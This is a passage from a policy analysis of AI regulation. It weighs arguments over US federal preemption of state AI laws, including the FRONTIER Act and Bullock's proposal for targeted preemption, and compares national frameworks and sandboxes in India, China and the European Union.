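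In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argue mainly that people need protection wherever they live. Advanced AI systems are "built in one state and used in all 50", they write, so a person's safety should not depend on a zip code. This spillover argument fits frontier models well, but it supports a federal minimum that states can exceed, since a resident of Ohio gains nothing from a rule that stops California from protecting people more than Congress does.

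The case for the ceiling depends on the cost argument, which is stronger for some laws than for others. A developer cannot easily train one model for Illinois and another for Texas, so conflicting rules about training could do real damage. However, Bullock judged in November 2025 that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers, though Illinois has since required audits.

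Bullock thinks frontier development is largely an interstate matter that Congress should ideally regulate, and he accepts that an early state law can lock in a bad rule. He does not oppose preemption in principle, but he objects to deciding everything at once. Nobody in the 1880s could have said which government should regulate electricity, because power then travelled only a few miles. Cities regulated it first, then states, and in 1935 Congress took over the regulation of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states.

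He proposes that Congress override only the kinds of state law that it replaces. A federal law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could displace California's protections for them, but not its rules for driverless cars. Congress can also deregulate on purpose, as it did in 1978 when it stopped states from controlling airlines' prices and routes. That law did not affect state rules on matters such as airport zoning. The moratorium would have overridden nearly every state law aimed at AI without replacing them.

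The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting Bullock's test, since its ceiling covers roughly the subjects it regulates. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still objects that state duties would end at once, while the private assessors meant to replace them would take years to establish. The group also complains that the ceiling would never expire and that loose drafting might extend it to laws protecting patients and consumers.

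*Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* raises the possibility that a court strikes down the bill's transparency duties, perhaps because they force companies to speak, but leaves its preemption of state laws in place. The country would then have no federal transparency duties and no state laws. Congress could add a few lines to the bill that delay preemption until the federal system works and cancel it if the federal duties are struck down.

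Some conservatives reject preemption outright. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. Their opposition matters for the race argument because it means a state can want light rules and still insist on its right to choose them.

### India, China and the European Union

India's national AI guidelines, published by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in November 2025, do not bind the states and set no minimum or maximum standard for state rules. They recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now, creating a national database of AI incidents, and making more use of sandboxes. Karnataka waited for the guidelines before opening its sandbox, but they gave it no new powers and did not stop it from proposing a liability clause stricter than anything they contain.

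India's central government can relax some national laws that a state cannot waive. For example, it can exempt start-ups from certain duties under the 2023 data protection law. The Bengaluru health company, which could get little relief from Karnataka, would have to apply to the central government for such an exemption.

China is the clearest case of central licensing. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* quotes political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who describes local officials developing their own models and leaders at the top deciding which to spread. By law, the national legislature's standing committee can suspend parts of a statute in named places for a fixed time. Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, also has special authority to vary national rules. In 2022 it adopted an AI regulation that allows trials of low-risk products before national standards exist.

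China's central government can stop a city from undercutting its neighbours or running a trial that endangers them. But this power does not remove the bias that Wang and Yang found in Chinese pilots, or stop companies from playing governments off against each other. Wu argues that technology companies in China and the United States exploit local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to influence regulators. If he is right, a national veto reduces regulatory competition but does not end it.

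The European Union combines a single AI law with national sandboxes. The AI Act applies in all 27 member countries, which generally cannot add restrictions on the matters it covers. Each country must set up at least one sandbox or join another country's, originally by 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and its parliament agreed to move that deadline to 2 August 2027 and to delay the main duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until 2 December 2027.

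A European sandbox offers a company less than a Utah waiver. A company that follows its agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the EU AI Act, but it remains liable under EU and national law for any damage its experiment causes others. When it leaves the sandbox, it receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. National authorities can suspend a test if they find a significant risk that cannot be reduced.

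The Act also sets minimum rules for testing high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. A Texas test can last 36 months before it needs an extension.

European countries can still compete for companies by giving faster answers or more help, neither of which puts customers at greater risk. A new EU law will also make liability stricter by treating software put on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product. An injured customer who proves that a defect caused the harm will not have to prove that the company was careless. It is less clear whether software still in a trial counts as being on the market.
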